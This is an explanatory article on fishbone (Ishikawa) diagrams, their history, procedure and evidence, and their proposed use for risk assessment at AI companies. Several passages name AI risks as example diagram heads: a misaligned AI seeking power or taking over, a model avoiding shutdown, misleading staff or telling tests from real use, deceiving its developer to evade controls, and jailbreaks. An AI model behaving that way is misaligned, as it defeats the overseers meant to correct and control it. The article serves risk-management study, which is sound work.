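# Fishbone (Ishikawa) Diagrams as a Risk Assessment Tool for AI Companies

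## What is a fishbone diagram, and how is one made?

A fishbone diagram is a drawing that links one unwanted event to its possible causes, grouped by category. It is also called a cause-and-effect diagram, or an Ishikawa diagram after the Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa. The unwanted event is the head of the fish, at the right-hand end of a horizontal line called the spine. Slanting lines called bones join the spine from above and below, one for each main category of causes. Shorter lines branch off each bone to show particular causes, and these may have their own branches for sub-causes.

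Quality teams often draw a fishbone diagram as part of a root-cause analysis, which is a structured search, usually after an incident, for the underlying causes whose removal would prevent a repeat. A team can also draw one before anything has gone wrong. The head is then an event the team wants to avoid, and the bones hold the things that might cause it, alone or in combination. Risk managers call these things risk sources. In both cases, the team reasons backward from the event to its possible causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends the method to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

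### Origin and name

Ishikawa (1915–1989) came to quality control from chemistry. He graduated in Tokyo in 1939, served two years in the navy and worked for a company that was trying to turn coal into liquid fuel. In 1947 he returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor and began research on coal briquettes. He thought statistics might help, so he asked the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE) for its materials on statistical quality control, the use of samples and measurements to keep a factory's output up to standard. According to JUSE's *Prof. Kaoru Ishikawa’s Work at University*, the society's managing director agreed on condition that Ishikawa lecture at its seminars, so he had to learn the subject.

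Published accounts date the diagram anywhere from the 1920s to the 1960s, but the best-supported date is 1953. JUSE's *A Parallel Chronology of Prof. Kaoru Ishikawa’s Life and TQC in Japan* lists Ishikawa's invention of the diagram under that year, along with its application to the production process at Kawasaki Steel's Fukiai Plant. JUSE is not a neutral source, since Ishikawa's father was its first president and Ishikawa taught there for decades. But it was close to the events and has no evident reason to make his invention look more recent than it was.

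The main alternative date is 1943, which Reshef gives in *Fishbone Diagram*, a University of Alberta teaching page. A 2023 article in *Cogent Engineering* adds that Ishikawa was explaining to engineers how to sort factors. He may well have sketched something similar for colleagues during the war, but in 1943 he was working at a liquid fuel plant. According to JUSE, he took up statistical methods only in 1948 and joined its quality control research group in 1949, and the chronology lists no diagram before 1953.

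Ishikawa was in elementary school for most of the 1920s, so that date could only refer to a forerunner of the diagram. The diagram spread in the 1960s. Joseph Juran, an American authority on quality, became interested in it after visiting Japan in 1960 and included it in his handbook under all three of its names. Ishikawa's own shop-floor manual was published in Japanese in 1968. A bibliography from JUSE (2015) dates the English version, *Guide to Quality Control*, to 1974, with revised editions in 1976 and 1982.

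In a 1968 passage that JUSE reprints, Ishikawa described a group whose diagram looked like a fish's skeleton but had only large bones. He told them that a good diagram also needs medium and small bones, and suggested they draw a "Godzilla" bone diagram, since the film monster had many bones, some very small. He kept the name "fishbone" because people in a plant found it easy to understand. His criticism still applies to any diagram that stops at the category headings, because a heading such as "equipment" is too broad to investigate.

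### The procedure

Koessler and Schuett describe a five-step procedure. They draw it from IEC 31010:2019 (the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques), the 1976 edition of Ishikawa's *Guide*, and a textbook by Rausand and Haugen.

The team first chooses a risk and writes it at the head of the diagram. Each diagram has one head, so a team assessing several risks needs a diagram for each.

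It then chooses the bones. Ready-made sets of categories exist for this, and in manufacturing most of the names begin with M. A common factory set is machine, manpower, material, measurement and method, with environment as a sixth. The "6Ms" that Koessler and Schuett take from an aviation safety textbook by Stolzer, Sumwalt and Goglia are different:

- machinery (equipment)
- manpower (people)
- milieu (environment)
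- methods and processes
- management
- money

This set replaces materials and measurement with management and money. Teams use various combinations of these categories, and service businesses sometimes use surroundings, suppliers, systems and skill instead. A team can also choose its own categories. Reshef's example diagram, about a lecturer's low teaching evaluations, has bones that include skills, communication, experience, recruiting, technology and students. The choice matters because people look for causes that fit the bones on the diagram. For example, a team using the factory set has no obvious place to write down a budget cut.

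Most of the work comes in the third step. For each bone, the team asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" and writes each answer as a line on the bone. It then asks the same question about each answer to find sub-causes, and continues until the answers stop being useful. The team asks "why?" about an event that has already happened, and "how might that occur?" about one that has not, since several different answers may then be possible.

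Another stopping rule, from Reshef, is to stop adding causes when the team reaches ones it has no authority to address. This is sensible for a factory team looking for something to repair, but it works poorly when the goal is to identify sources of risk, because a cause outside the team's control may be the most important one to record.

Next, the team reviews the whole diagram for consistency and coverage. Koessler and Schuett ask that the categories and causes include technical, human and organisational aspects. A category with no causes listed is worth a second look, since it may have none or the team may not know about them.

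Last, the team discusses which causes matter most. This takes judgement, and the
diagram is little help because, as Reshef points out, it does not rank causes by importance, and a minor cause takes up as much space as a serious one.

### An example: the failure of an aircraft tyre

Koessler and Schuett illustrate the steps with an example from Stolzer and colleagues, in which the head is the failure of a plane's tyre. Under machinery, one cause is mismatched tyres, and a sub-cause is replacing an old tyre with a newer version. In the following list, the machinery branch comes from that example, and the entries under the other bones are invented to show how a team might continue the diagram.

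- **Head: a plane's tyre fails**
  - Machinery
    - The tyres do not match
      - A newer version has replaced an old tyre
  - Manpower
    - A mechanic misjudges how worn the tyre is
      - The mechanic has had no training on this type of tyre
  - Milieu
    - Debris on the runway cuts the tread
      - Nobody swept the runway after building work
  - Methods and processes
    - Crews check the tyre pressure too rarely
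      - The maintenance schedule dates from a lighter aircraft
  - Management
    - Managers put off tyre changes
      - Their targets reward on-time departures and nothing else

Each step to the right answers "how might that occur?" about the line above it, and the questioning can continue past the end of the list. Somebody could ask why the newer tyre was fitted next to old ones, and learn that the store had run out of the old version and the mechanics had no rule for that case. That cause belongs under methods or management, although the questioning began under machinery. Other entries fit two categories from the start, such as postponed tyre changes, which could go under money or management. Reshef notes that some causes belong to more than one category and some to none. For a team that wants a complete list of causes, including each cause matters more than which bone it goes on.

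### Ishikawa's three versions

Koessler and Schuett describe a procedure in which the team chooses the categories first and then looks for causes. Reshef, drawing on Ishikawa's *Guide*, lists this as one of three procedures, under the name dispersion analysis. "Dispersion" means scatter in statistics, and the original question was why the measurements of a product varied from one item to the next. Because the team chooses the categories first, it tends to leave out causes that fit none of them. It may also overlook small causes. Either way, it can miss an important cause without ever discussing it.

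In cause enumeration, the team lists every cause it can think of before choosing categories or drawing anything. It then sorts the list into related groups, names each group and draws the diagram with the groups as bones. The list is likely to be fuller because no headings have narrowed the team's thinking. However, the diagram is harder to draw because the list mixes large causes, small causes and causes of causes. This method suits a team that does not yet know what its categories should be.

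In production process classification, the bones are the steps of a process, in order. BPI Consulting's *Dr. Ishikawa Seven Quality Tools* (2017) describes a centre line that follows the production process, with everything that could affect quality attached to the stage where it arises. The method also works for services. SAS's statistical software manual, *The ISHIKAWA Procedure*, includes a diagram of air travel quality with bones for pre-flight, in-flight and post-flight service. For the aircraft tyre, the bones might be purchase, fitting, inspection, take-off and landing, and the team would ask how each one could contribute to a failure.

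People who know the process find this version easy to build and read. Reshef names two drawbacks. First, similar causes recur. The untrained mechanic, for example, would appear under both fitting and inspection. Second, causes that combine several factors are hard to show, particularly when the factors enter at different stages. Koessler and Schuett present the process version as the form the method took when its purpose was product quality, but Reshef's summary of the *Guide* suggests that it was one of three forms.

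### What the finished diagram contains

Every line on a finished fishbone diagram is the team's hypothesis about something that could cause the event. Reshef calls the diagram a heuristic tool that helps people organise their thoughts, and says most of its value comes from the process of making it, which yields leads for further investigation. Reshef also warns that team members may bring a political agenda to the meeting, and that the opinion of the most powerful may then prevail. Readers cannot tell from the diagram alone whether this happened.

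The possible causes on a fishbone diagram have to be checked against data. Ishikawa counted the diagram among seven elementary tools of quality control, and the other six all use numbers. They include the check sheet for counting occurrences, the histogram, the scatter diagram for seeing whether two quantities move together, and the control chart for following a process over time. In a list from his 1985 book, which *Seven basic tools of quality* reproduces, he added that the cause-and-effect diagram "is not precisely a statistical technique". In the tyre case, an airline that suspected mismatched tyres could use its maintenance records to compare the failure rates of mismatched and matched sets. If the rates were the same, mismatching would be a much less likely cause, however plausible it had looked on the diagram.

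The diagram does not show how likely each cause is, so a reader cannot tell whether runway debris appears every week or once in twenty years. It also does not show which causes must occur together to produce the failure. Suppose a slightly soft tyre survives an ordinary landing and bursts only when the aircraft is also overloaded. The soft tyre and the overload would sit on separate bones, just as they would if either could burst the tyre on its own.

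### Its place in risk assessment

Gaps of this sort are easier to accept in a method meant for the start of an assessment. Koessler and Schuett follow the international standard ISO 31000:2018 in dividing risk assessment into three parts. Risk identification means finding risks and their sources, risk analysis means studying their causes, consequences and likelihood in more depth, and risk evaluation means deciding whether a risk is acceptable or calls for action. Koessler and Schuett place the fishbone method under identification, next to scenario analysis, which works forward from imagined futures to the risks they would bring. They acknowledge that some techniques contain elements of more than one part. The last step of the fishbone procedure, in which the team discusses which causes matter most, is already close to risk analysis.

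Several related techniques take the study of causes further, and some of their diagrams look rather like a fishbone.

A fault tree joins causes with AND and OR gates, which show whether all of the causes or any one of them must occur for the event to happen. Koessler and Schuett note that the fishbone method can be seen as a special type of fault tree analysis that adds categories of causes. A fishbone diagram has no gates, however. In a causal map, any cause or effect can link to any other, and the links can form loops, whereas the lines of a fishbone all run towards the head. A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards in between. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for ways the controls on a system can fail to keep it safe even when no part breaks. In the tyre example, an STPA team would examine a case where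 mechanics checked the pressure exactly as the manual required, but the manual was wrong for that aircraft.

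## What did Koessler and Schuett propose, and who has taken it up?

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett chose risk assessment techniques for AGI companies from candidates that included fault trees, causal maps, bow ties and STPA. The techniques were meant to help with catastrophic risks, which they loosely defined as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They reviewed existing techniques and did not develop new ones. They wrote that many of the techniques would be obvious to risk managers in other industries, and they wanted to make sure AI companies knew about them too. They warned that the techniques would not be enough and that companies should also test their models for dangerous capabilities.

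### How they chose ten techniques

Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010:2019, the standard that also underlies their fishbone procedure. They then looked for techniques in fields with a long tradition of risk assessment: finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They read textbooks and international agencies' guidelines, and consulted risk management experts. They collected more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

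Four criteria shortened the list. A technique had to apply to risks to society as a whole, which ruled out business impact analysis because it deals only with a company's financial risks. It also had to account for rare but extreme events, which counted against value at risk, a measure of what an investor could lose under normal market conditions. The third criterion removed techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because AI companies seemed to have no routine tasks that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. The fourth removed many techniques developed for hardware, because hardware failures seemed much less critical.

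Koessler and Schuett said that companies should reconsider the third exclusion if employees were assigned to oversee a dangerous AI system. That situation is closer now than in 2023. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes human operators who routinely sort through alerts from the automated monitors of AI systems. Missing one of these alerts could be serious.

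Koessler and Schuett prioritized the remaining techniques that can examine complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, or clarify future developments. They preferred qualitative techniques because it is hard to quantify the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened, but they kept some quantitative ones. Where several techniques were very similar, they picked one to represent the group.

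The fishbone method represents such a group. In their appendix, Koessler and Schuett leave out what-if analysis, in which workshop participants ask "what if?" about a system, because the fishbone method already does this implicitly. They leave out a more structured version of what-if analysis because its fixed guide words give participants less freedom. They also exclude root-cause analysis, which they consider too general to use without a more concrete technique.

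Koessler and Schuett's treatment of fault trees is harder to follow. They exclude fault tree analysis partly because fault trees are implicit in fishbone diagrams, and partly because fault tree analysis may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. But fishbone diagrams are even simpler, since they have no logic gates. Koessler and Schuett answer that the fishbone's categories add structure. They include fishbone diagrams for that structure, the picture they produce, their backward reasoning and their simplicity. They don't cite the ability to examine complex interactions, although it was one of their main priorities.

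### The grade: "recommended"

Koessler and Schuett give each of the ten techniques one of three grades. The fishbone method has the middle one.

| Grade | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk typologies and taxonomies (classifications of risks); the Delphi technique (rounds of expert forecasts, with the experts' names hidden from one another); risk matrices (grids that usually rank risks by likelihood and consequence) |
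| Recommended | Scenario analysis; the fishbone method; causal mapping; bow tie analysis |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis (expert forecasts of how some events would change the likelihood of others); STPA; checklists |

The grades reflect how much effort a technique takes as well as how powerful it is. STPA is among the most thorough techniques on the list, but it has the lowest grade because, Koessler and Schuett explain, it takes a lot of time to learn and apply. They advise companies to start with bow tie analysis and use STPA to expand on complex issues. So the fishbone's higher grade does not mean they expect it to find more than STPA. But a company that adopted only the three strongly recommended techniques would have a classification of its risks, some forecasts and a ranking, but no diagram that traces a risk back to its causes.

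### What would go at the head

Koessler and Schuett suggest several kinds of head for an AI company's diagrams. The broadest is an ultimate catastrophe, such as "takeover by a misaligned power-seeking AI", meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and tries to accumulate resources. Researchers have already outlined many such catastrophes, and the diagram would fill in how each one might happen.

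A narrower head is a single dangerous capability (something a model can do) or propensity (something it tends to do). The paper's examples are "AI system has situational awareness" and "AI system seeks power". Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which may, for instance, let it tell a test from real use. Seeking power is also a possible cause of the takeover in the first diagram, so a company could make an entry in one diagram the head of another. Koessler and Schuett note that a risk source may have its own sources, and that it often makes sense to assess it as a risk in its own right.

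The head can also be an unwanted event during a training run or an evaluation, such as a model avoiding shutdown. Some of the bones would then be the model's dangerous capabilities and propensities, and others would be the researchers and the evaluation process. The team would ask, for example, how a model might mislead the staff and whether it is ever unmonitored. This is the most practical of the proposals, because the company can change its staffing and test procedures before the test begins.

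Finally, a company could use the process version of the diagram, in which the bones would be the steps of developing a model, from planning to monitoring after release. The team would ask how each step affects a given risk. In their section on taxonomies, Koessler and Schuett list stages that could serve as bones, including data, model architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and deployment. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that adapts it afterwards. For other diagrams, they suggest taking categories from existing risk taxonomies or from the driving forces in a scenario analysis, such as regulation or the number of competing companies.

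The finished diagram would supply material for other techniques. A causal map could show how the risk sources on different bones affect one another. A bow tie diagram could show the same causes along with the safeguards between them and the event.

Koessler and Schuett do not work out any of these examples in full. Their only fishbone diagram is for the aircraft tyre, and they acknowledge that their suggestions for AI companies are fairly general. A company using these suggestions would have to find the sub-causes itself.

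### The stated benefits

Koessler and Schuett expect the fishbone method to miss fewer risk sources than ordinary brainstorming, because it makes people work through a set of categories and keep asking about causes. They cite no trial that tests this. They add that the diagram helps a team explain risks to researchers and managers, and that the method is simple and takes less time than others.

They also value it for its backward reasoning, which they contrast with most other risk assessment techniques. But they describe STPA as reasoning backward too, from undesired events to the controls that failed to prevent them. They say the same of fault trees in the appendix, and note that the left side of a bow tie diagram is in effect a fault tree. They may still be right about "most other techniques", since scenario analysis, the Delphi technique and several others do not start from an unwanted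 event. The backward reasoning is useful to a company whose only other technique is scenario analysis. It adds little for a company that already uses fault trees or STPA, which would mainly choose a fishbone diagram because it is quick.

Koessler and Schuett write that because the method is simple, companies could just try it and see whether it helps. They suggest using it to investigate the sources of dangerous capabilities and propensities, in the abstract or before a company trains, fine-tunes or evaluates a new model. In a survey they cite, 94% of 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before training, and 98% agreed that they should do so before deployment.

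A trial of this kind is cheap, but its result could be misleading. A team that has filled a whiteboard with causes will probably feel the meeting was useful, even if everyone already knew those causes. If the members listed the causes they could think of before the meeting, they would at least see what the diagram had added. Koessler and Schuett warn that any technique can create a false sense of security if the people using it lack the right skills or knowledge. They also say companies need to make sure the results affect decisions, which may be harder and more expensive than holding the workshop.

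### Later endorsements

Since 2023, at least four works on AI risk management have included the fishbone method. They differ on whether a team should draw the diagram before or after an event.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) presents the fishbone diagram as a way to identify potential causes of a problem before it occurs. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote this catalogue at the AI Standards Lab for people who draft standards and codes of practice, and put its text in the public domain so that drafters could copy it. Their example has "AI systems generate toxic content" at the head, with one branch for training data that contains toxic material and another for a successful jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its training should have made it refuse.

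This is the most concrete AI example in any of the four works, but it has only two major causes and no sub-causes. A team that continued the diagram might ask why the toxic material was still in the data, and find that the company's filter worked well only in English. The example is also less clearly about the future than the description around it. AI systems have often produced toxic content, so a team could draw the same diagram to explain a past incident.

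Gipiškis and colleagues clearly drew on the 2023 paper or something very close to it, since their section on risk assessment contains eight of its ten techniques in the same order. They deliberately describe each measure without saying whether or when anyone should use it, so their entry on the fishbone diagram is not quite a recommendation. They mark some measures in the catalogue as experimental, but not the fishbone diagram.

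Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also present the method as one to use before an event occurs, listing it among the techniques for identifying risk sources. They cite Koessler and Schuett on its usefulness when uncertainty is high, and repeat the pair's caution about risks such as competitive dynamics.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, are more specific about when to use a fishbone diagram. They want companies to carry out open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of risks to look for. If the testers find a new and severe risk, the company sorts through the findings in stages, examining those that remain more thoroughly each time. It can use a fishbone diagram, among other techniques, early in this process. The paper points to the fault trees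 and event trees of the nuclear and aviation industries for the detailed modelling that comes later.

Their example of a new risk factor is long context length, which lets a model take in a large amount of text while it is answering. A model that can read long documents could pick up knowledge of dangerous biology during use, whereas developers might have assumed that a model could help with the subject only if it had learned it in training. In a case like this, the team already has a finding to explain, but no harm has occurred yet.

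Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a different use in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that over 30 countries and international organisations helped guide. In a table of risk identification practices, they call fishbone diagrams well-established tools for root-cause analysis and add that researchers have proposed using them for "structured analysis of AI risk incidents". That would ordinarily mean investigating after something has gone wrong, but their source appears to be Campos and colleagues, who meant analysing what testers find before any harm occurs. The difference matters because incident investigators can use records to check which causes were present, whereas a team looking ahead has to judge which causes are plausible.

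The four works are also less independent than they look. Koessler and Schuett thank Siméon Campos, Malcolm Murray and Zeshen Chin for their input or comments. Campos and Murray later co-wrote the 2025 framework, Murray was a chapter lead of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Chin co-wrote the 2024 catalogue. Henry Papadatos co-wrote both the 2025 framework and the paper by Ziosi and colleagues. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the idea has spread among people who read one another's work. None of the four passages on the method reports a trial of it on an AI risk.

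### Do AI companies use it?

None of those passages names a company that draws fishbone diagrams, either. In the *International AI Safety Report* table, Bengio and colleagues write that several developers run bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws, and that numerous developers use threat modelling, which maps how somebody could misuse a system. For fishbone diagrams, they mention only proposals by researchers. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett wrote that companies already had taxonomies for some AI risks, and probably already did scenario analysis and some causal mapping on whiteboards, but they did not say that companies used the fishbone method.

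In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored 12 safety frameworks published by AI companies on 65 criteria derived from the framework by Campos and colleagues. Scores for risk identification ranged from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. Most of the companies monitor two to four types of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none commits to a process for discovering new types.

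The closest thing to a fishbone diagram in these documents is Meta's threat modelling. Meta names catastrophic outcomes and maps how each could come about. One of them is an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and Meta lists the capabilities that would make this possible. Like a fishbone diagram, this method works backward from an outcome to its causes. But Meta organises the causes into scenarios, each describing one route to the outcome, whereas the categories of a fishbone diagram are meant to make a team look for causes in several areas, including staffing and management.

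Stelling and colleagues also found that no company has published a commitment to feed red-teaming results into its risk models, which is the step where Campos and colleagues suggest using a fishbone diagram.

These scores are limited evidence about practice because they measure what companies promise in public. A team could draw fishbone diagrams every week without its company's safety framework mentioning them. Companies also have a reason to leave such details out, because they might be fined for breaking a commitment to use the diagrams. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own.

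### Legal duties after an incident

The law may give companies more reason to use the method after an incident than before one. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the main reporting duties. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report a serious incident within 2 days if it severely and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within 10 days if somebody dies, and within 15 days in other cases. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

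The European law's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. The Californian one also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An investigation under the Californian law could therefore have a near miss at the head of its diagram.

A deadline for informing an authority puts a company under pressure to explain what happened, but does not in itself require the company to find the root cause or to use any particular method to look for it. A company can draw a fishbone diagram in two days, but would probably need longer to check the causes listed in it.

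Checking these possible causes depends on records the company kept before the incident. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving technical information, such as what users asked, what actions an AI agent took and how its permissions changed. They also recommend keeping organisational records, including changes to the design, the safeguards in place and who approved what. Both kinds would help a team decide which causes to cross off its diagram. Some causes would still be uncertain, because companies that deploy AI systems may not be able to monitor all the text users give a model.

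## Does the method find causes that people would otherwise miss?

Koessler and Schuett expect the fishbone method's categories and repeated questions to give it an advantage over ordinary brainstorming, but they acknowledge that both can fail. If a team leaves out an important category, it misses the causes that belong there. Asking "why?" may produce nothing new when people have already thought about a problem for a long time, and the diagram then only organizes what they already know.

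A direct test would give some teams a fishbone diagram and others a blank sheet, allow both groups the same amount of time, and compare their answers with a list of confirmed causes. The closest experiments compare the fishbone with other diagrams, or a different diagram with a written list.

### The fishbone against other diagrams

Doggett (2004), in *A Statistical Comparison of Three Root Cause Analysis Tools*, had undergraduates use the fishbone diagram and two alternatives. In an interrelationship diagram, a group draws arrows between factors and counts how many go into and out of each one. A current reality tree starts from several unwanted effects and traces chains of logic back to a core cause. The students were taking a course on team problem solving and worked in groups of ten to thirteen. Each week, Doggett asked them to find the root cause of a different problem using a different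 method.

Of the original 107 students, 72 completed questionnaires. They rated the fishbone easier to use and read than the current reality tree, and better than both alternatives at identifying categories of causes. Their ratings of how well the three methods found root causes did not differ significantly.

The groups' answers did not match these ratings. Doggett checked whether each group had named a root cause, and whether that cause was specific enough to act on and would seem reasonable to an outsider. Groups using the fishbone seldom named a specific root cause, and only one named a cause that was both specific and reasonable. Groups using the interrelationship diagram usually named one, but the quality was mixed because they tended to pick the factor with the most outgoing arrows and stop there. Students found the current reality tree by far the hardest, but groups using it also usually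 named a root cause, and in over half the cases it was a good one. These groups took 30 minutes on average, compared with 26 for each of the other methods.

This counts against using the fishbone to settle on one cause. Listing causes is a different task, because a team can write down every relevant cause and still disagree about which one is the root. The number of causes listed is closer to what Koessler and Schuett had in mind, and the fishbone groups recorded fewer factors on average than the interrelationship groups. Neither result is strong evidence, because 107 students make at most ten groups of that size, and Doggett judged whether their answers were reasonable, not whether they were true. Still, a company that tried all three methods and asked its staff which they preferred would probably have chosen the fishbone.

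Bjørnson, Wang and Arisholm (2009), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Root Cause Analysis in Post Mortem Analysis*, compared the fishbone with a looser diagram that is closer to a causal map. Their controlled experiment studied the reviews that small software teams hold after a project, without an experienced facilitator. Teams using the looser diagram were better at identifying possible root causes and found more specific starting points for improving their work. They also found more causes that explained more than one problem, according to a later summary by Lehtinen, Mäntylä and colleagues (2015) in *Diagrams or structural lists in software project retrospectives*. Bjørnson and colleagues attributed the fishbone's weaker results to its strict hierarchy and poor layout.

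However, the researchers had changed the procedure as well as the diagram, so that each member would take a more active part. People who have to contribute individually may well think of more causes whichever diagram they use. The experiment supports the new version of the review as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from replacing the fishbone.

### A diagram against a written list

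Lehtinen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the procedure the same and changing only how the causes appeared on the wall. They studied 11 student teams at Aalto University in Finland, each spending five months developing software for a paying customer. Every team held two reviews, one during the project and one at the end. The facilitator recorded the causes as a causal map in one review and as an indented list in the other, and the order of the two formats was random.

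At each review, the team chose two problems by vote and spent 40 minutes on each. Members wrote down causes alone for five minutes, spent 15 minutes presenting them and suggesting more, and then repeated both steps.

The teams found an average of 107 causes with the map and 94 with the list. Nine of the eleven teams found more with the map, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). If the two formats were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from one cause fewer with the map to about 27 more.

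People found much the same kinds of causes with the map as with the list. Lehtinen and colleagues sorted all 2,247 causes by the type of problem and the part of the project where it occurred, which gave 84 possible combinations. The counts per combination were closely correlated between the two formats (r = 0.90). The most common combination, poor output from management work, came up 107 times with the map and 106 with the list. For someone looking for overlooked risks, this is more discouraging than the uncertain difference in totals, because one cause of a kind nobody had considered could matter more than thirteen of a familiar kind.

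The map made a clearer difference to how the teams connected causes. With the map, 7.5% of causes explained more than one effect, compared with 3.5% with the list, a significant difference (p = 0.010). The teams also found significantly more causes three steps back from the problem when they used the map, but not at deeper levels. This is some evidence that a drawing helps people follow a chain of causes further. The comparison can't show the effect of asking "why?", because the teams did that in both reviews.

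These results need some caution because, as Lehtinen and colleagues point out, a count of causes doesn't show whether they are correct or relevant. Lehtinen also facilitated every review and wrote down the causes, knowing that the team expected the map to do better. In the second reviews, 17 of the 22 problems were the same as in the first, so the students had often thought about them before. Randomising the order should have kept this repetition from favouring either format, but it may have made the two sets of causes more alike.

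The larger limitation is that neither format was a fishbone. The indented list shares one of the fishbone's weaknesses, because a team has to repeat a cause under each effect it explains. But neither the list nor the map had categories chosen in advance, so the experiment gives some evidence about whether drawing helps but doesn't test whether the fishbone's categories do. The lists also averaged 94 causes, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from the team's procedure, such as having everyone write alone before the discussion starts.

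### When a category is missing

Psychologists have studied the effect of categories more directly, using fault trees with some of the branches removed. The original experiments are by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of a paper from 1978. One of their trees showed the reasons a car might fail to start. It had seven main branches:

- insufficient battery charge
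- a defective starting system
- a defective ignition system
- a defective fuel system
- other engine problems
- mischief or vandalism
- all other problems

One group saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches but kept the last branch, "all other problems", where they could put the missing causes.

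Suppose the first group assigned 40 cases to the three branches and 5 to "all other problems". If the second group realised what was missing, they should have assigned about 45 cases to "all other problems". In the experiments, people assigned too few. Fischhoff and colleagues also gave the task to experienced mechanics, who did not fully make up for the missing branches either. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but a tree without that branch still looked more complete to them than it was.

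The same thing could happen with a fishbone diagram. The tyre diagram looks complete but has no bone for money, so a team could work through its five bones without mentioning that the airline had bought cheaper tyres. Many fishbone diagrams also have no bone for "all other causes", so the team would not get even the weak reminder that the mechanics got.

There is some dispute about why people underestimate what is missing from a fault tree. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. To tell these apart, they varied how credible the story behind the tree was and, separately, observed people coming up with causes for a fault.

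The explanations have different consequences for a fishbone. Availability means that causes not on the page are harder to think of. This would be the most serious problem for a risk team, because nobody would suggest the missing cause. Ambiguity means that the branches have unclear boundaries, so someone might count a faulty starter as a battery problem. This would do little harm on a fishbone, since the cause would still be on the diagram, just on a different bone. Credibility means that people trust that whoever made the tree included everything important. A team would be more likely to do this if it received its categories from a head office or a standard than if it chose them itself.

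These results may not fully apply to fishbone teams, because the participants judged somebody else's finished tree, whereas a fishbone team makes its own diagram and can add a bone at any time. The participants also estimated how often a car fails for a given reason, which is a different task from thinking of the reasons. The effect could be smaller when people build the diagram themselves, although they would then rely on their own idea of what the categories should be.

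The missing-branch effect also supports part of Koessler and Schuett's argument. If people give too little weight to causes whose branch is missing, adding the branch should help them remember those causes. A good set of categories could therefore improve on brainstorming, particularly if it covers areas the team tends to neglect. But a team that chooses its own categories is likely to leave out those same areas. Reviewing the finished diagram for coverage may not help much, because the reviewers, like the mechanics, would be looking at a diagram that seems complete.

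### A study of AI developers

The nearest evidence from AI involves a bow tie diagram. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 developers at IBM, all from different product teams, who were building AI agents. These are systems that use tools and carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. Towards the end of an interview lasting about an hour, each developer chose one risk their team had already tried to reduce and placed it at the centre of a bow tie. They then added its causes and consequences, and the safeguards against each.

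Lee and colleagues give agent errors, tool failures and unexpected user behaviour as examples of causes. They don't report how many causes the developers listed or how often each one came up, because they were interested in the safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's action. The study shows that developers can fill in a cause diagram for a real AI product in part of an hour. But it had no comparison group that listed causes without a diagram, so it can't show whether the developers found any they would otherwise have missed.

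The choice of risk makes this even harder to judge. The developers had already worked on the risk they analysed, so they presumably knew many of its causes before they began. Koessler and Schuett expect asking "why?" to be least productive in this situation. A fishbone diagram of the same risk might have produced much the same list.

Other parts of the interviews reveal more about what a team of developers might overlook. When they discussed their products, 19 of the 35 raised inaccurate models and 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace. They paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Lee and colleagues conclude that the developers' ways of identifying risks centred on whether the product would work and whether people would use it, not that the developers were unaware of wider effects. Nine developers said they had little guidance and relied on their own judgement.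 If a team like this chose the bones of a fishbone diagram, those would probably focus on the product too.

The participants were also likely to be better at this than most people. Lee and colleagues recruited only people with experience handling risks in AI agents, all of whom worked at one company with an ethics board and its own governance tools.

### Problems that a better diagram would not solve

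Sometimes a group mentions a cause that doesn't appear in its diagram. *Fishbone diagrams*, an article on methodological issues in cause-and-effect analysis, describes 22 workshops in six organisations, where employees, middle managers and staff from other functions looked for the causes of strain and enthusiasm in office and other knowledge work. An analysis of selected bones found that the diagrams only partly reflected the discussions. A few words on a line leave little room for an explanation or a disagreement, so anyone who later reads only the diagram may think the group missed something it had discussed at length. Notes or a recording would help, whichever type of diagram the group used.

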